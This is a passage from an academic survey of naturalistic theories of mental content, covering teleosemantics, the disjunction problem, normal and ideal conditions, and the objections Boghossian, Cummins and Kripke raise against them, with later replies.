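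The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports another objection from Fodor. Natural selection may well have increased the size of the brain, or set aside one region for faces and another for sounds, but it is much less plausible that selection worked on individual representations. Brains are too plastic and differ too much from one another, and nobody inherits a representation of skyscrapers or film stars. Millikan can reply with her notion of a *derived* function. In her example, which Martinez repeats, a chameleon has a device whose function is to match its skin to whatever it sits on. If the chameleon sits on something whose colour no chameleon has met before, its skin is still supposed to take on that colour. The new skin colour gets its function from the device that produces it, which gets its own function from selection. A learning mechanism could give new functions to new states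 in the same way, and perhaps so could the training of a machine-learning model.

A harder problem is that natural selection does not seem to determine exactly what a state is for. Fodor argues that rabbits that freeze in response to anything that looks like a dog survive just as well as rabbits that freeze in response to dogs, because in practice they are the same rabbits. It is then unclear why we should say that selection favoured sensitivity to dogs and not to dog look-alikes. According to the encyclopedia, Millikan and Neander both reply that the correct explanation of the rabbits' success mentions dogs, since dogs eat rabbits and most look-alikes do not. Nicholas Agar answers that the correct explanation should instead mention predators of a certain sort, because avoiding them helped the rabbits and it made no difference that these predators were dogs.

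The best-known example of this problem involves frogs. When a small dark thing flies past, a frog enters a perceptual state that causes it to shoot out its tongue. On Millikan's account, the state means something like *this is food*, because catching such things helped frogs only when the things were nutritious. But as Martinez points out, most bugs around frogs are nutritious, so detecting bugs was just as good for frogs as detecting food. *This is a bug* therefore seems an equally good candidate. Neander thinks the function of the state's *producer*, the frog's visual system, should fix the content. That system responds to things because they are small, dark and moving, so on her view the state means only *this is small, dark and moving*.

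These candidates also imply different normal conditions. Suppose someone flicks a lead pellet past the frog and it snaps. If the state means *food*, the frog has made a mistake, and a place where people flick pellets is an abnormal one. If the state means *small, dark, moving thing*, the frog's perception is accurate even though the pellet isn't food. On this reading, the state doesn't represent such things as nutritious, although the fact that they usually are explains why snapping is a good habit. We would need to know what selection favoured before we could say which conditions are normal for the state, and selection appears to be compatible with several answers.

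Neander tries to narrow them down by asking which property the visual system responds to *as such*. She discusses toads, which respond to small dark things because they are small and dark, and cannot tell a bug from any other small dark thing. Martinez agrees that this helps, but notes that statements about which property caused a response depend a good deal on context. For example, the biologists who first described the relevant cells in the frog reasonably presented them as a system for detecting an accessible bug. On Neander's theory, contents can be no more determinate than causes.

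The same appeal to causes makes it hard to say why the state is about anything outside the frog. Light from the bug forms a pattern on the frog's retina, and the pattern affects the brain. Call the bug's visible features C, the pattern of light Q and the brain state R. If C affects R only by way of Q, a theorem of information theory known as the data-processing inequality applies:

I(R; Q) ≥ I(R; C).

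The brain state carries at least as much information about the light as about the bug, so Neander adds a principle about functions. When C and Q are both candidates for the content of a state R, the content is C if R is supposed to respond to C *by way of* Q and is not supposed to respond to Q by way of C. This gives the right answer if visual systems have the first function and lack the second. Martinez doubts that Neander can claim this while also tying functions to what the toad can discriminate, since it discriminates patterns of light at least as well as it discriminates bugs.

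Indeterminacy differs from circularity but can lead to it, because a theorist with several equally good accounts of what selection favoured might choose the one on which the state means what she already took it to mean. Neander tries to avoid this by arguing that, in the toad's case, *small, dark, moving thing* is the most useful content for a scientist who wants to explain how the animal processes information. This reason doesn't depend on a prior view of what the state means, but it suggests that a scientist with a different question might be right to assign a different content.

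### Ideal conditions and what people would say

Another proposal takes normal conditions to be ideal ones, in which a person has all the time, memory and knowledge she needs to get the right answer. Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) contains a well-known argument against using such conditions to explain meaning, as part of a sceptical argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* point out that Kripke presents the sceptical argument as Wittgenstein's argument as it struck him, and doesn't endorse it.

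Suppose that someone means addition by "+". One might think that this consists in her being disposed to answer any question of the form "x + y = ?" with the sum. But she has a finite brain and a finite life, and some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them. In a variant of Kripke's example, let *quaddition* be the function

x ⊕ y = x + y if both numbers are short enough for a person to work with, and 5 otherwise.

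Every answer she is actually disposed to give when she makes no mistakes fits quaddition as well as addition. To say that she means addition, we have to appeal to what she would say about very long numbers if she had a larger brain and a longer life.

Kripke asks how anyone could know what a speaker would say if we stuffed her head with extra brain matter. She might go mad or start to follow some other rule. Fodor's answer, which Boghossian reports with approval, is that we accept idealizations in science without knowing everything that would be true if they held. Nobody knows everything that would happen if real molecules met the conditions of the ideal gas laws, but we know that the volume of an ideal gas would vary inversely with the pressure on it. Boghossian cautions that we can't show that a tortoise can overtake a hare by pointing out that it would if it were much bigger and faster.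 Some idealizations are legitimate and others are not, and nobody has a systematic account of the difference. Boghossian thinks it is up to Kripke to show that the idealization about addition is illegitimate.

Fodor's reply deals with the complaint that we don't know enough about ideal conditions, but not with Kripke's further objection about circularity. If a larger brain might lead the person to say anything at all, we have to restrict the ideal conditions to those in which it helps her do what she was trying to do. That means giving her the means to carry out her intention to *add*. If she had meant quaddition, the same help would have led her to answer "5". The ideal conditions therefore depend on what she means, so using them to define what she means is circular.

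The comparison with gases fails here. We can describe an ideal gas as one whose molecules take up no space and do not attract each other, without mentioning the relation between pressure and volume that we derive from this description. To use the same method for "+", someone would have to describe the improved brain without mentioning addition, and then show that it adds.

### Stored knowledge and Cummins's caloric

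Beliefs about dogs raise the problem in a different form. For any dog to cause D if it has a fair chance, the person must be able to recognize dogs from the front and from behind, asleep and running, and by sound as well as by sight. Cummins argues in *Covariance II* that, according to the computational theory of cognition, this takes a great deal of stored knowledge. On that theory, which Fodor also accepts, the mind infers what probably caused a pattern of stimulation, using what it already knows about how things look and sound. For example, speech in an unfamiliar language is mostly unbroken noise to a person, and she can hear the words only after she has learned the language.

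So D covaries with dogs only if the person has the right stored knowledge. That knowledge consists of states with content. If we include it in the normal conditions under that description, we have the definitional kind of circularity again.

Fodor anticipated this objection in his 1987 book *Psychosemantics*, in passages that Cummins quotes. His example is protons, which nobody could detect without instruments and a good deal of physics. He replies that the theory doesn't have to mention any of this. It needs only a reliable correlation between protons and a certain symbol, and some mechanism that produces the symbol specifically in response to traces that protons leave. In practice such a mechanism works by drawing sound inferences, but the theory requires only that it track protons, however it does so. In Fodor's view, the phrase "mechanisms of belief fixation" doesn't presuppose content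 either. To have a belief is to be in a state with a certain causal role, so we can identify the mechanisms by their effects without using semantic terms.

Cummins agrees that this avoids the semantic terms. He thinks it shows how little that achieves, because anyone can do it:

1. Find an actual occasion on which a dog caused D, and call it O.
2. Whatever mechanism was responsible on that occasion, call it M.
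3. Say that D means *dog* because, if M were to operate on any dog in circumstances like those of O, D would result.

This formulation uses no semantic terms. But according to the computational theory, M is a process of inference from stored knowledge, so after explaining content in terms of covariation, we are now explaining covariation in terms of content. Cummins thinks that a theorist can't give both explanations without weakening one of them, and that we should give up the covariation theory of content because the computational theory's own explanations rely on content.

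Cummins compares this with a story about caloric, the fluid that chemists once believed made things hot. Someone tells you that a thing's temperature depends on how much caloric it contains, and you ask what caloric is. It would be circular to answer that caloric is whatever increases in a thing when you raise its temperature. So they tell you to put a pan of tap water on a lighted stove, and say that caloric is what the mechanism at work there causes to increase in the water. This answer isn't circular, and it picks something out, but you still have no idea what caloric is.

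Cummins also thinks that the theorist can specify the conditions only by example. A mind with limited time and memory has to rely on assumptions that are only usually true, so no improvement in its circumstances would remove every error. If there is no general description of the conditions in which any dog would cause D, the theorist can only give an example of success and say "conditions like that".

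Fodor's reply answers the charge of definitional circularity but not the explanatory charge. He would probably say he doesn't need to answer the second charge, because D's having its content *consists in* the correlation, and how the brain maintains that correlation is a separate question for psychologists. This has some merit, since we can say what a clock is without describing its gears. It is also often reasonable to begin by pointing at examples, as people did with water long before anyone knew it was made of hydrogen and oxygen. But chemists who investigated those samples could explain water in terms of things that are not water. If Cummins is right, psychologists who investigate the mechanism behind D find further states with content, and the same question arises about each of them.

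The regress would stop if some states, perhaps simple sensory responses to an edge or a patch of red, tracked the world without any stored knowledge. A defender could explain the content of those states by covariation alone, then treat them as part of the normal conditions for slightly more complicated states, and continue upwards until she reached *dog*. This would answer the explanatory charge, but it would also commit her to the view that the knowledge we use to recognize dogs reduces to knowledge about edges and colours. Philosophers have tried for centuries to carry out such reductions, with little success. Cummins's argument also depends on the computational theory of cognition. A defender who thinks that perception involves no inference can ignore it, although she would have to explain in some other way how people recognize so many different-looking dogs.

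### Resolving disagreements

Normal conditions also appear in accounts of particular concepts. Many philosophers hold that something is red if and only if it would look red to normal observers in normal circumstances, and others give similar accounts of beauty and moral rightness. In *A theory of normal and ideal conditions* (1999), Philip Pettit asks how the conditions in such formulas get their content. If normal circumstances are just those in which red things look red, the formula is true but uninformative.

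Pettit proposes that people identify favourable conditions by resolving their own disagreements. Suppose a scarf looks red to one person and orange to another, or looks red in the shop and orange in the street. People assume that something has interfered with one of the responses, rather than that the scarf is both colours, and they look for a difference that could explain it, such as the shop's lighting or a pair of tinted glasses. If they find one, they discount responses made in those conditions from then on. Favourable conditions are those that people would not discount under this practice. People can therefore decide which lights to distrust without having a list of favourable conditions or knowing the scarf's real colour beforehand.

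This is better than relying on majority judgement. If 17,000 people mistake a cow for a horse on a dark night, they will agree with each other at the time, but they will disagree with their earlier judgements when they see the cow in the morning, which gives them a reason to distrust judgements made in the dark. It doesn't matter how frequent each condition is. Even if most nights were dark and most people went out only at night, they could still discover that daylight was better for telling horses from cows. A mistake would persist only if no change of light, distance or observer ever led anyone to respond differently.

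Pettit's proposal therefore answers the charge of definitional circularity for colour concepts, but not for thought in general. The people in the example have beliefs about the scarf and want to reconcile them, so their practice already involves states with content. We can't avoid mentioning beliefs by describing the practice as a tendency to adjust whenever the same object produces two different responses, because a scarf can produce the responses for both *red* and *soft* without anyone needing to adjust. The responses for *red* and *orange* conflict because the scarf can't be red all over and orange all over at once. Responses conflict when they can't both be true, so they must already have contents in order to conflict.

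## Boghossian's objections from background beliefs and indistinguishable causes

Boghossian argues that every account of normal conditions must fail, whether it appeals to evolution, learning or ideal circumstances. These accounts are all *type 1 theories*, which rely on a type 1 situation, where only the things a symbol refers to can cause it to occur. The theorist must be able to describe that situation in naturalistic terms.

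Boghossian has two reasons for thinking that nobody can describe conditions that rule out misidentification. Some causes are impossible to tell apart from the right one, and people's other beliefs can lead them to misidentify things they see perfectly well.

### Causes that nobody could tell apart

Philosophers call words such as "water" and "gold" natural kind terms. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam proposed that such a word refers to whatever natural kind most of the local samples belong to. Some of the stuff that people have called gold is iron pyrites, but most of it is gold, so the pyrites are an impurity and the word does not refer to them. Similarly, "water" refers to H₂O because most of our samples are H₂O.

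Putnam imagined XYZ, a liquid that an ordinary person would call "water" but that has a different chemical structure. XYZ alone does not refute type 1 theories, because people could tell it from water in some situations, and a theorist could choose one of those. Boghossian therefore describes another substance, ABC, which is plentiful on Pluto. ABC is a different substance from H₂O, but the difference would show only in gravitational fields like those inside black holes, where no human body could survive long enough to take a measurement.

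1. On a type 1 theory, "water" refers to whatever can cause "water" thoughts in the chosen situation.
2. The chosen situation is one that a human being could be in.
3. In every such situation, ABC would affect people exactly as H₂O does.
4. So if H₂O can cause "water" thoughts in the chosen situation, ABC can too.
5. The theory therefore implies that "water" refers to both H₂O and ABC.
6. But "water" refers only to H₂O, the kind that most local samples belong to.

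Steps 5 and 6 contradict each other. Boghossian sees no reason why ABC should be impossible, since physicists do not classify molecules by what humans can survive. He thinks the theory is wrong to require that a person be able, at least in principle, to tell H₂O from ABC in order to mean H₂O and not ABC. This requirement is a form of the verificationism that Fodor accepted in his early account.

Fodor later tried to avoid this result by adding a condition about actual history, that a symbol can mean X only if some X has caused it to occur. If all ABC is on Pluto, it has never caused "water" to occur. Boghossian replies that no unicorn has ever caused a thought, so under this condition "unicorn" could have a meaning only if it were built from simpler concepts, and nobody has shown that every concept without instances is built this way. He also changes the example so that traces of ABC are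 in our lakes and rivers and occasionally cause "water" thoughts. ABC then meets the condition about history, but it is still only an impurity, like pyrites among gold, and "water" still does not refer to it.

Boghossian had made a more abstract version of this argument in 1989. Let O be the optimal conditions and R a concept. A theory of this type requires that, for every R,

if O holds, then if a person judges that something is R, it is R.

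This might be true of pain, since a person in the right conditions perhaps can't be wrong about whether she is in pain. But a thing's shape does not depend on what anyone judges it to be, so it is unclear why any conditions should guarantee that our judgements about shape are true. Boghossian concedes that this won't convince anyone who doubts that wholly objective properties exist. The ABC example is more persuasive, because it relies only on a widely accepted view about what "water" refers to.

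The first premise is the weakest. Millikan would reject it, because on her account content depends on which conditions explain a state's past successes, not on everything that could cause the state. If nearly all the water that kept our ancestors alive was H₂O, traces of ABC are not part of that explanation. (In a footnote to the 1989 paper, Boghossian declines to say whether Millikan's theory is of the kind he is attacking.) The objection is harder for Stampe to answer. He can say that a particular thought is about the H₂O that caused it, but what the thought represents this liquid *as* depends on what would cause such a thought under the fidelity conditions, and ABC would cause it too.

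A theorist could try to make the absence of ABC a normal condition by saying that conditions are normal when they are like those around here, where there is no ABC. This would exclude ABC on Pluto, but it wouldn't exclude traces of ABC in the local rivers. To exclude those, she needs a reason for counting ABC as abnormal that doesn't depend on what "water" means. Rarity isn't enough, because dogs may be a rare cause of a rabbit's alarm and still be what the alarm is about.

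### Magpies and background beliefs

Magpies and currawongs are Australian birds that people can learn to tell apart. A currawong might still make someone think "magpie" if she believes there are no currawongs in Australia, or that magpies make the call that currawongs in fact make. Or she might believe that the Pope is always right and has said that this bird is a magpie.

Boghossian uses these examples to illustrate *belief holism*, the view that what a person comes to believe in response to something depends on what else she believes, so that almost anything can cause almost any belief in someone with suitable background beliefs. This is a claim about how people form beliefs. It differs from semantic holism, the much more controversial view that the content of each belief depends on its relations to many others. Fodor rejects semantic holism but accepts belief holism, which is all that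 Boghossian needs for this argument:

1. In a type 1 situation for "magpie", only magpies can cause the thought "magpie".
2. Almost anything can cause that thought in someone with suitable background beliefs.
3. So a type 1 situation must exclude every set of beliefs that would lead her from something else to "magpie".
4. There is no end to these sets of beliefs, and they could be about almost anything.
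5. A naturalistic theory has to exclude them without using semantic or intentional terms.
6. No naturalistic description of a situation could do this.

If B₁, B₂, B₃ and so on are the misleading sets of beliefs, the situation has to guarantee that

not B₁, and not B₂, and not B₃, and so on without end.

Boghossian does not prove step 6. He says it seems incredible that such a description could exist, and the obvious candidates do fail. Good light and healthy eyes don't correct a false belief about which birds live in Australia. Someone whose brain works just as it evolved to work can still pick up false beliefs from a bad field guide.

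A person with no beliefs about birds would probably be unable to recognize a magpie. (Cummins's argument about stored knowledge relied on a similar point.) So the theorist can't exclude all beliefs about birds and has to remove only the ones that mislead, which is difficult because the same belief can either help or mislead. If someone believes that the only large birds nearby are magpies, this will help her in a valley where it is true and mislead her in the next valley, where it is false, although nothing in her brain has changed. The theorist would need to describe her surroundings as well as her brain, and to say how her beliefs have to fit those surroundings, which sounds very much like saying that the beliefs must be true.

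### Whether anyone could recognize the conditions

Boghossian's 1989 paper argues that no naturalistic description of a type 1 situation exists. It does not argue for the separate claim that nobody could ever know that a given description was correct. To describe a situation that lacks the misleading beliefs, a theorist would have to know in naturalistic terms what it takes to have each of them. If she knew that, she would already have a theory of content and would not need normal conditions. Boghossian confines this argument to beliefs that people form through perception, partly to give the theory its best chance. The argument therefore does not depend on cases in which thinking about horses leads someone to think about cows.

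In 1991 Boghossian added an argument for the second claim. Suppose a situation C really is type 1 for "magpie", and a theorist wants to certify this. She has to show that nobody in C has any of the misleading beliefs. To show that someone lacks a belief, she needs to know a necessary condition for having it and check that the person doesn't meet it. But type 1 theorists usually offer only sufficient conditions for content. A person who doesn't meet a sufficient condition for a belief may still have it, so the theorist cannot rule it out. If she has conditions that are both necessary and sufficient, she can check for any particular belief, but she can never finish checking because the list of misleading beliefs is endless.

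In *Content and Justification*, a review of Boghossian's collected papers, Littlejohn (2009) objects that optimal conditions may exist even if we cannot describe them in naturalistic terms. Someone might have independent reasons, such as the way thoughts cause actions, for thinking that content depends on physical facts. Littlejohn concludes that Boghossian may have shown that naturalism is unsatisfying, but not that it is unsound. This seems right about naturalism as a general view. But Boghossian wanted a naturalistic *theory* to remove the mystery of how molecules can guarantee a belief about composers, and a theorist who cannot tell whether her condition is sufficient has not removed it.

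The endless list of misleading beliefs is less of an obstacle than it looks, because one general fact can exclude any number of things. If we know that a box is empty, for example, we know that it contains no violins, books or anything else without checking for each. The theorist likewise doesn't need to check misleading beliefs one by one if they have something in common that she can describe. The difficulty is that they seem to have nothing in common except that they mislead.

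### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor replaced his optimal-conditions account with a theory based on what he called *asymmetric dependence*, in which foxes cause D only because dogs do. If dogs stopped causing D, foxes would stop too, but dogs would still cause D if foxes stopped, perhaps because the person's eyesight improved. In terms of possible worlds, or ways things might have been, some world in which only dogs cause D is more like ours than any world in which other things cause D and dogs do not.

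Fodor's theory has no normal-conditions clause, but Boghossian argues that it still relies on a type 1 situation. Suppose that dogs, foxes and wolves all cause D. In some nearby worlds only dogs and foxes cause it, in others only dogs and wolves do, and in no nearby world do dogs alone cause it. We could not then say that the other causes depend on dogs in particular, because they might equally depend on the more complicated property of being a dog with either foxes or wolves as a further cause. The theory can single out dogs only if there is a world in which dogs alone cause D, and that world is a type 1 situation.

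Fodor answered that a true type 1 theorist takes her situations to be possible under the laws of nature, whereas his own are not. Foxes cause D by a law, so any world in which they don't cause D breaks that law. Boghossian grants the difference but says it doesn't matter to his objections, because Fodor's worlds break only psychological laws and are still physically possible. This reason seems insufficient for the ABC example, because step 2 of that argument limits the theorist to situations that human beings could be in, and Fodor might choose a world in which people have different bodies.

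Boghossian has a further objection that applies to such worlds. Fodor needs the world in which only H₂O causes "water" thoughts to be nearer than the one in which only XYZ does. Let *h* be the size of the change that would let people detect H₂O infallibly, *x* the same for XYZ, and *i* the change that would make people use "water" for XYZ and not for the kind that local samples belong to. The H₂O world is nearer if

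h < x + i.

Fodor in effect assumes that *h* and *x* are equal, so any change *i* makes the XYZ world further away. He adds that this change counts whether or not we describe it as a change in people's intentions. But *h* and *x* may be very different. In Boghossian's example, a tiny alteration to the tissue in our noses would give XYZ an unmistakable foul smell, while making H₂O equally unmistakable would take much larger changes. If *h* is greater than *x* + *i*, the XYZ world is nearer, and the theory gives "water" the wrong meaning. Fodor could avoid this by giving *i* more weight, but his reason would be that *i* is a change in what people intend, which a naturalistic theory cannot appeal to.

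### Miller, Podlaskowski and later replies

Alexander Miller, who has discussed Boghossian's case several times, calls its target *reductive dispositionalism*, the view that content consists in a person's dispositions, described in naturalistic terms. In *Does "Belief Holism" Show That Reductive Dispositionalism About Content Could Not Be True?* (2003; abstract on PhilPeople), Miller separates three objections. The circularity objection is that a theorist can't exclude misleading beliefs without mentioning content. The open-endedness objection is that there are too many to exclude, and the certification objection is that she could never confirm that she had excluded them all. Miller argues that all three fail, and that optimal-conditions theories have to be assessed case by case.

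Miller seems to be right about open-endedness and certification. If an endless list defeated a theory, it would also defeat much of science, where laws hold only "other things being equal" and nobody can list everything that might interfere. *Reconciling semantic dispositionalism with semantic holism* (Podlaskowski 2010) attributes this point to McManus (2000). The certification objection concerns what we can know about a theory, not whether it is true. The circularity objection is harder to dismiss. A physical description might exclude beliefs without mentioning them, but a theorist needs some reason to expect that it will, and so far nobody has proposed a description that plausibly would.

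Podlaskowski concedes that Boghossian's objections defeat any account on which content depends only on relations between symbols and things in the world, which would include Stalnaker's account and Fodor's early one. He proposes that the content of a symbol also depends on a person's dispositions to use it in inferences. For example, someone might think "magpie" when she finds droppings on the path, because she believes that where there are magpie droppings there are magpies. If content depended only on relations between symbols and the world, normal conditions would have to exclude droppings as a cause. Podlaskowski instead treats her disposition to make this inference as part of what gives "magpie" its content.

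This would be a good answer to an argument from semantic holism, which is how Podlaskowski reads Boghossian, but it works less well against belief holism. Someone who calls a currawong a magpie on the Pope's authority makes a mistake, but it is hard to say why if the disposition behind her inference also helps to fix what "magpie" means. Podlaskowski relies on appropriate conditions to separate the dispositions that fix content from those that lead to errors, and he grants that these conditions may have to exclude interference from other dispositions. But he stays neutral about what the conditions are, so he still has to answer Boghossian's original question.

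Jared Warren tried to specify the conditions in 2020. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality*, Warren's normal situations are those in which nothing, such as drunkenness, exhaustion or mind-altering chemicals in the air, interferes with a person's general cognitive functioning. On his account, she means addition by "+" if she gives the sum in the overwhelming majority of such situations and her share of other answers tends towards zero as she makes more attempts.

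Miller and Olivia Sultanescu, his coauthor on the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, object to this proposal on grounds close to the open-endedness objection he had rejected in 2003. She might mean any of infinitely many functions instead of addition, and they ask how a situation could exclude all of them unless its description already included that she means addition. Warren could answer that having the disposition *constitutes* meaning addition, so he doesn't have to exclude the alternatives separately. Miller and Sultanescu reply in their notes to the entry that he still has to specify the normal situations so that addition is the function that results, without presupposing that she means addition.

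Warren can at least specify "sober and rested" without first deciding what anyone means. Berg (2025), in *Problems for 'standard' dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*, takes up Guardo's question of why a person's dispositions when she is sober, rather than when she is drunk, should fix what she means. Berg notes that oxygen also changes how people answer, and that we wouldn't call it interference. Warren appeals to the conditions in which our cognitive mechanisms evolved and developed, which included oxygen. Berg also doubts that the stability condition excludes every alternative. For example, a rule could require the sum on every attempt except the prime-numbered ones, when it requires some other answer. Primes become rarer as numbers get larger, so the share of attempts that require another answer tends towards zero.

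Warren's proposal is better suited to slips in arithmetic than to misidentified birds. A rested person who adds the same numbers many times will usually correct an occasional mistake. But someone who believes that there are no currawongs in Australia may call every currawong there a magpie, even when she is sober and looks many times, and then her share of wrong answers will not tend towards zero.

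Båve, in *Semantic Dispositionalism Without Exceptions*, argues that critics have exaggerated the number of exceptions. They list a few and add "and so on", but he has not found a long list anywhere. On his own account of the concept *and*, a person who has it would immediately infer "snow is white" from "snow is white and grass is green" if she considered the inference and had no motivating reason against it. She must also be ready to infer the combined claim from the two separate ones. The phrase "no motivating reason against it" covers any number of beliefs that might have stopped her, such as an eccentric theory of logic, so it answers the open-endedness objection well. But "considering", "inferring" and "having a reason" are all intentional terms, so the account isn't naturalistic in Fodor's sense.

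Båve also thinks that having the concept *horse* plausibly consists in a disposition to apply it in response to certain perceptions, not a disposition to apply it to all and only horses. Someone who calls a cow a horse on a dark night might then be exercising the disposition that gives her the concept. This explains how she can have the concept and still make the mistake, but not why the concept refers only to horses and not to everything that can look like one.

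### States that do not depend on beliefs

The argument from background beliefs does not apply to a creature without beliefs. When a frog snaps at a passing pellet, no background belief affects its response. Boghossian grants, for the sake of argument, that we might know in naturalistic terms what a state must be like to count as a belief. If nothing in the frog meets that condition, a theorist can rule out all of the endlessly many beliefs that could mislead it, without knowing what would give each one its content.

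Some human responses also seem independent of most of what a person believes. *Epistemological Holism and Semantic Holism* describes someone alone on a sailboat who hears a roar just behind her. She knows a lion could hardly be there, but the thought of one may still frighten her at first, and she may start looking for another explanation only after she has turned around. If her first response comes from a mechanism that doesn't use what she knows about lions and the sea, a theorist explaining that response can leave those beliefs out of the normal conditions, but must still account for whatever made the noise.

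The argument from indistinguishable causes, by contrast, applies more easily to simple states than to "water", because there are many real things that a frog can never tell from a bug, whereas Boghossian had to invent a substance that people could never tell from water. On a type 1 theory, the frog's state therefore can't mean *bug*, but at most *small, dark, moving thing*, which is what Neander thinks it means anyway. This result is a much weaker objection to the theory than the one about "water", because few people are as confident that a frog's state refers to bugs and not to pellets as we are that "water" does not refer to ABC.

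Simple states have another disadvantage because they do not depend on beliefs. Fodor used belief holism to explain why a thought about cows is not a thought about the patterns of stimulation through which people detect cows. Someone who knows enough can recognize a cow from almost any glimpse or sound, so there is no definite set of patterns for the thought to be about. A frog has no such knowledge, and a fairly narrow range of patterns on its retina produces its response. Fodor's reason for saying that our thoughts are about cows therefore does not apply to the frog, whose state might be about those patterns instead.

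## What a state means when conditions are not normal

Suppose someone has met all of these objections. She can list normal conditions for D, such as good light, a short distance and healthy eyes, without presupposing content, and only dogs cause D in these conditions. She still has to show that D means *dog* when a fox causes it in dim light, because that is when she needs D to be false.

The table compares three hypotheses about what D means.

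| Cause of D | D always means *dog* | D always means *dog in good light* | D means *dog* in good light and *dog or fox* in dim light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog in good light | True | True | True |
| Dog in dim light | True | False | True |
| Fox in dim light | False | False | True |

Most people would accept only the first hypothesis. The second implies that a person who correctly recognizes a dog at dusk is wrong, and the third implies that she is never wrong. But all three give the same results in good light, so nothing that happens in normal conditions can show which is correct.

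### Carrying content over to abnormal conditions

Fodor used Stampe's tree rings to argue that the third hypothesis is hard to exclude. Suppose that a tree's rings represent its age under normal conditions, and that insects then add some rings. We can infer at most that these rings *would* have represented the tree's age correctly if they had formed normally, not that they now represent it incorrectly. Similarly, we can't infer that water boils at 100°C on a mountain from the fact that it does at sea level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that someone could make the rival claim that D means *dog or fox* in poor light, which is compatible with its meaning *dog* in good light.

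Stampe could reply that his definition already covers abnormal conditions. Compare two ways of using the normal conditions N:

- If N holds, R means whatever causes it.
- R means whatever would cause it if N held.

The first leaves open what R means when N does not hold. The second applies whether or not N holds, and is closer to what Stampe and Stalnaker say. A sugar cube in a dry cupboard is soluble because it would dissolve in water. In the same way, D in dim light could mean *dog* because dogs would cause it in good light.

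This reply is fair, but it assumes good light is the right condition to put in the definition. D also has a stable tendency to respond to both dogs and foxes in dim light. The theorist needs a reason why her chosen tendency, and not this one, determines what D means at dusk. Fodor thinks finding such a reason is the same task as solving the disjunction problem.

He suggests that a function could provide the reason, by connecting what a state does in good conditions with what it means in bad ones. He imagines that tree rings are Mother Nature's calendar, and that she sometimes makes them while slightly drunk. The drunken rings still represent the tree's age, because she makes them for the same purpose as the others. Insect damage that merely looks like a ring has no such purpose and represents nothing. Similarly, a heart that has stopped beating still has the function of pumping blood.

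On this view, the state's function mostly determines its content, as normal conditions had seemed to do. The function also has to stay the same when conditions change. If a smoke detector rings a factory bell during the day and a burglar alarm rings it at night, a ring at midnight does not falsely mean that there is a fire, because the bell has two functions in two sets of conditions, neither of which is abnormal. A theorist could point to D's history to show that it is not like this bell. If responding to foxes at dusk never helped anyone, D presumably did not acquire a second function in those conditions.

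### Keeping the conditions out of the content

The second hypothesis puts the normal conditions into D's content. Whenever D occurs in normal conditions, there is a dog, but there is also a dog in normal conditions:

P(dog | D, N) = P(dog and N | D, N) = 1.

When conditions are normal, D covaries with "there is a dog" exactly as closely as with "there is a dog and conditions are normal", so the covariation can't favour the simpler content. Speaks used a similar point to argue that, on Stalnaker's account, anyone who believes anything must also believe that conditions are optimal. The problem with the longer content is that D would be false when the dog is seen at dusk, because conditions then aren't normal.

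We know that a voltmeter is for measuring voltage, so we can leave clean terminals out of what its reading means. For a living thing, we can ask what made its response useful. A rustle in the grass is a better sign of a dog when the air is calm, but freezing helps a rabbit when a dog is near, whether or not the wind is blowing. This is a good reason to leave the weather out of what the rabbit's alarm means.

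Other background conditions are harder to leave out. Freezing presumably works because dogs notice moving things more easily than still ones, so this fact is part of the explanation of why it helps. But Millikan's account suggests that the alarm does not mean *there is a dog nearby that notices movement*. *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation* (Mendelovici 2016) illustrates the reason with Millikan's example of beavers. A beaver that senses danger slaps the water with its tail, and the others take cover. For this to help them in the usual way, the place and time of the splash have to correspond to the place and time of some danger, so the splash means that there is danger there and then. Water also has to carry the sound, but it does this all the time, so there is nothing about the water for a particular splash to correspond to. Likewise, dogs notice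 movement whether or not a rabbit is alarmed, so a particular alarm does not correspond to this fact either.

This does not exclude conditions that come and go. If freezing helps only when the dog has not yet seen the rabbit, the alarm might mean *there is a dog nearby that hasn't seen me*. I doubt

 that many people have firm views about whether a rabbit's alarm is this specific. A person's thought that there is a dog in the garden is clearly not about whether the dog has seen her.

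### Dogs and images of dogs

Even in good light, a dog causes D only by producing a pattern on the person's retina, so normal conditions don't exclude the pattern as a cause. In poor light, a fox may produce the same pattern and so cause D too. Across all conditions, then, D covaries better with the pattern than with dogs. Excluding poor light removes this difference, but it doesn't make D covary better with dogs than with the pattern.

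The rival to the intended content can also be something outside the organism. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, discusses migratory birds that keep track of places by responding to magnetic fields. A bird's internal state might covary with both Florida and geomagnetic south, and in normal conditions a bird heading for one is also heading for the other.

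Functions seem to help again, because objects in the world usually matter more to an organism than its own sensory states. A dog eats rabbits, for example, not retinal images. This reply works best if a state's content depends on how the organism uses the state, as Millikan holds. Neander focuses on how the visual system produces the state, so she needed a separate principle to explain why it represents an object in the world rather than the image on the retina.

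Robert Rupert's *best test theory* doesn't rely on functions or normal conditions. According to the encyclopedia, it applies to mental terms for natural kinds, and such a term means the kind whose members most efficiently cause it. If three out of three dogs that a person meets cause the mental term D, and only four out of six foxes do, D means *dog*, even though foxes have caused it more often. But every dog that she sees causes D through a retinal image, so the images cause D at least as efficiently as the dogs do. Rupert can exclude the images only because they are presumably not a natural kind. That seems reasonable, but it doesn't help with concepts such as *chair*, which don't stand for natural kinds.

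Artiga and Sebastián argue in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation* that more recent theories that rely only on information have the same weakness, because they still assign contents at the wrong distance and do not fully solve the problem of error.

### Thoughts about dogs when no dog is present

The encyclopedia's notes point out that being asked what kind of animal is named Fido can cause D in someone who is sober, well rested and sitting in good light, and that she has no false belief. Many things can cause a thought about dogs, and the thought is about dogs whatever caused it. Fodor calls this feature of meaning *robustness*.

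Robustness is therefore a separate problem from error. *Robustness without asymmetry* argues that teleological theories would not explain robustness even if they succeeded in setting aside the sources of error. A theorist could add that in normal conditions nobody is thinking about anything else, but "thinking about" is an intentional term.

Counting causes doesn't solve the problem. The encyclopedia gives the example of a child who has often heard "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" but has rarely seen a pig and doesn't always recognize one. The question might be a more efficient cause of her pig-thoughts than pigs are. On Rupert's theory, if questions count as a natural kind, her symbol for pigs would then mean the question.

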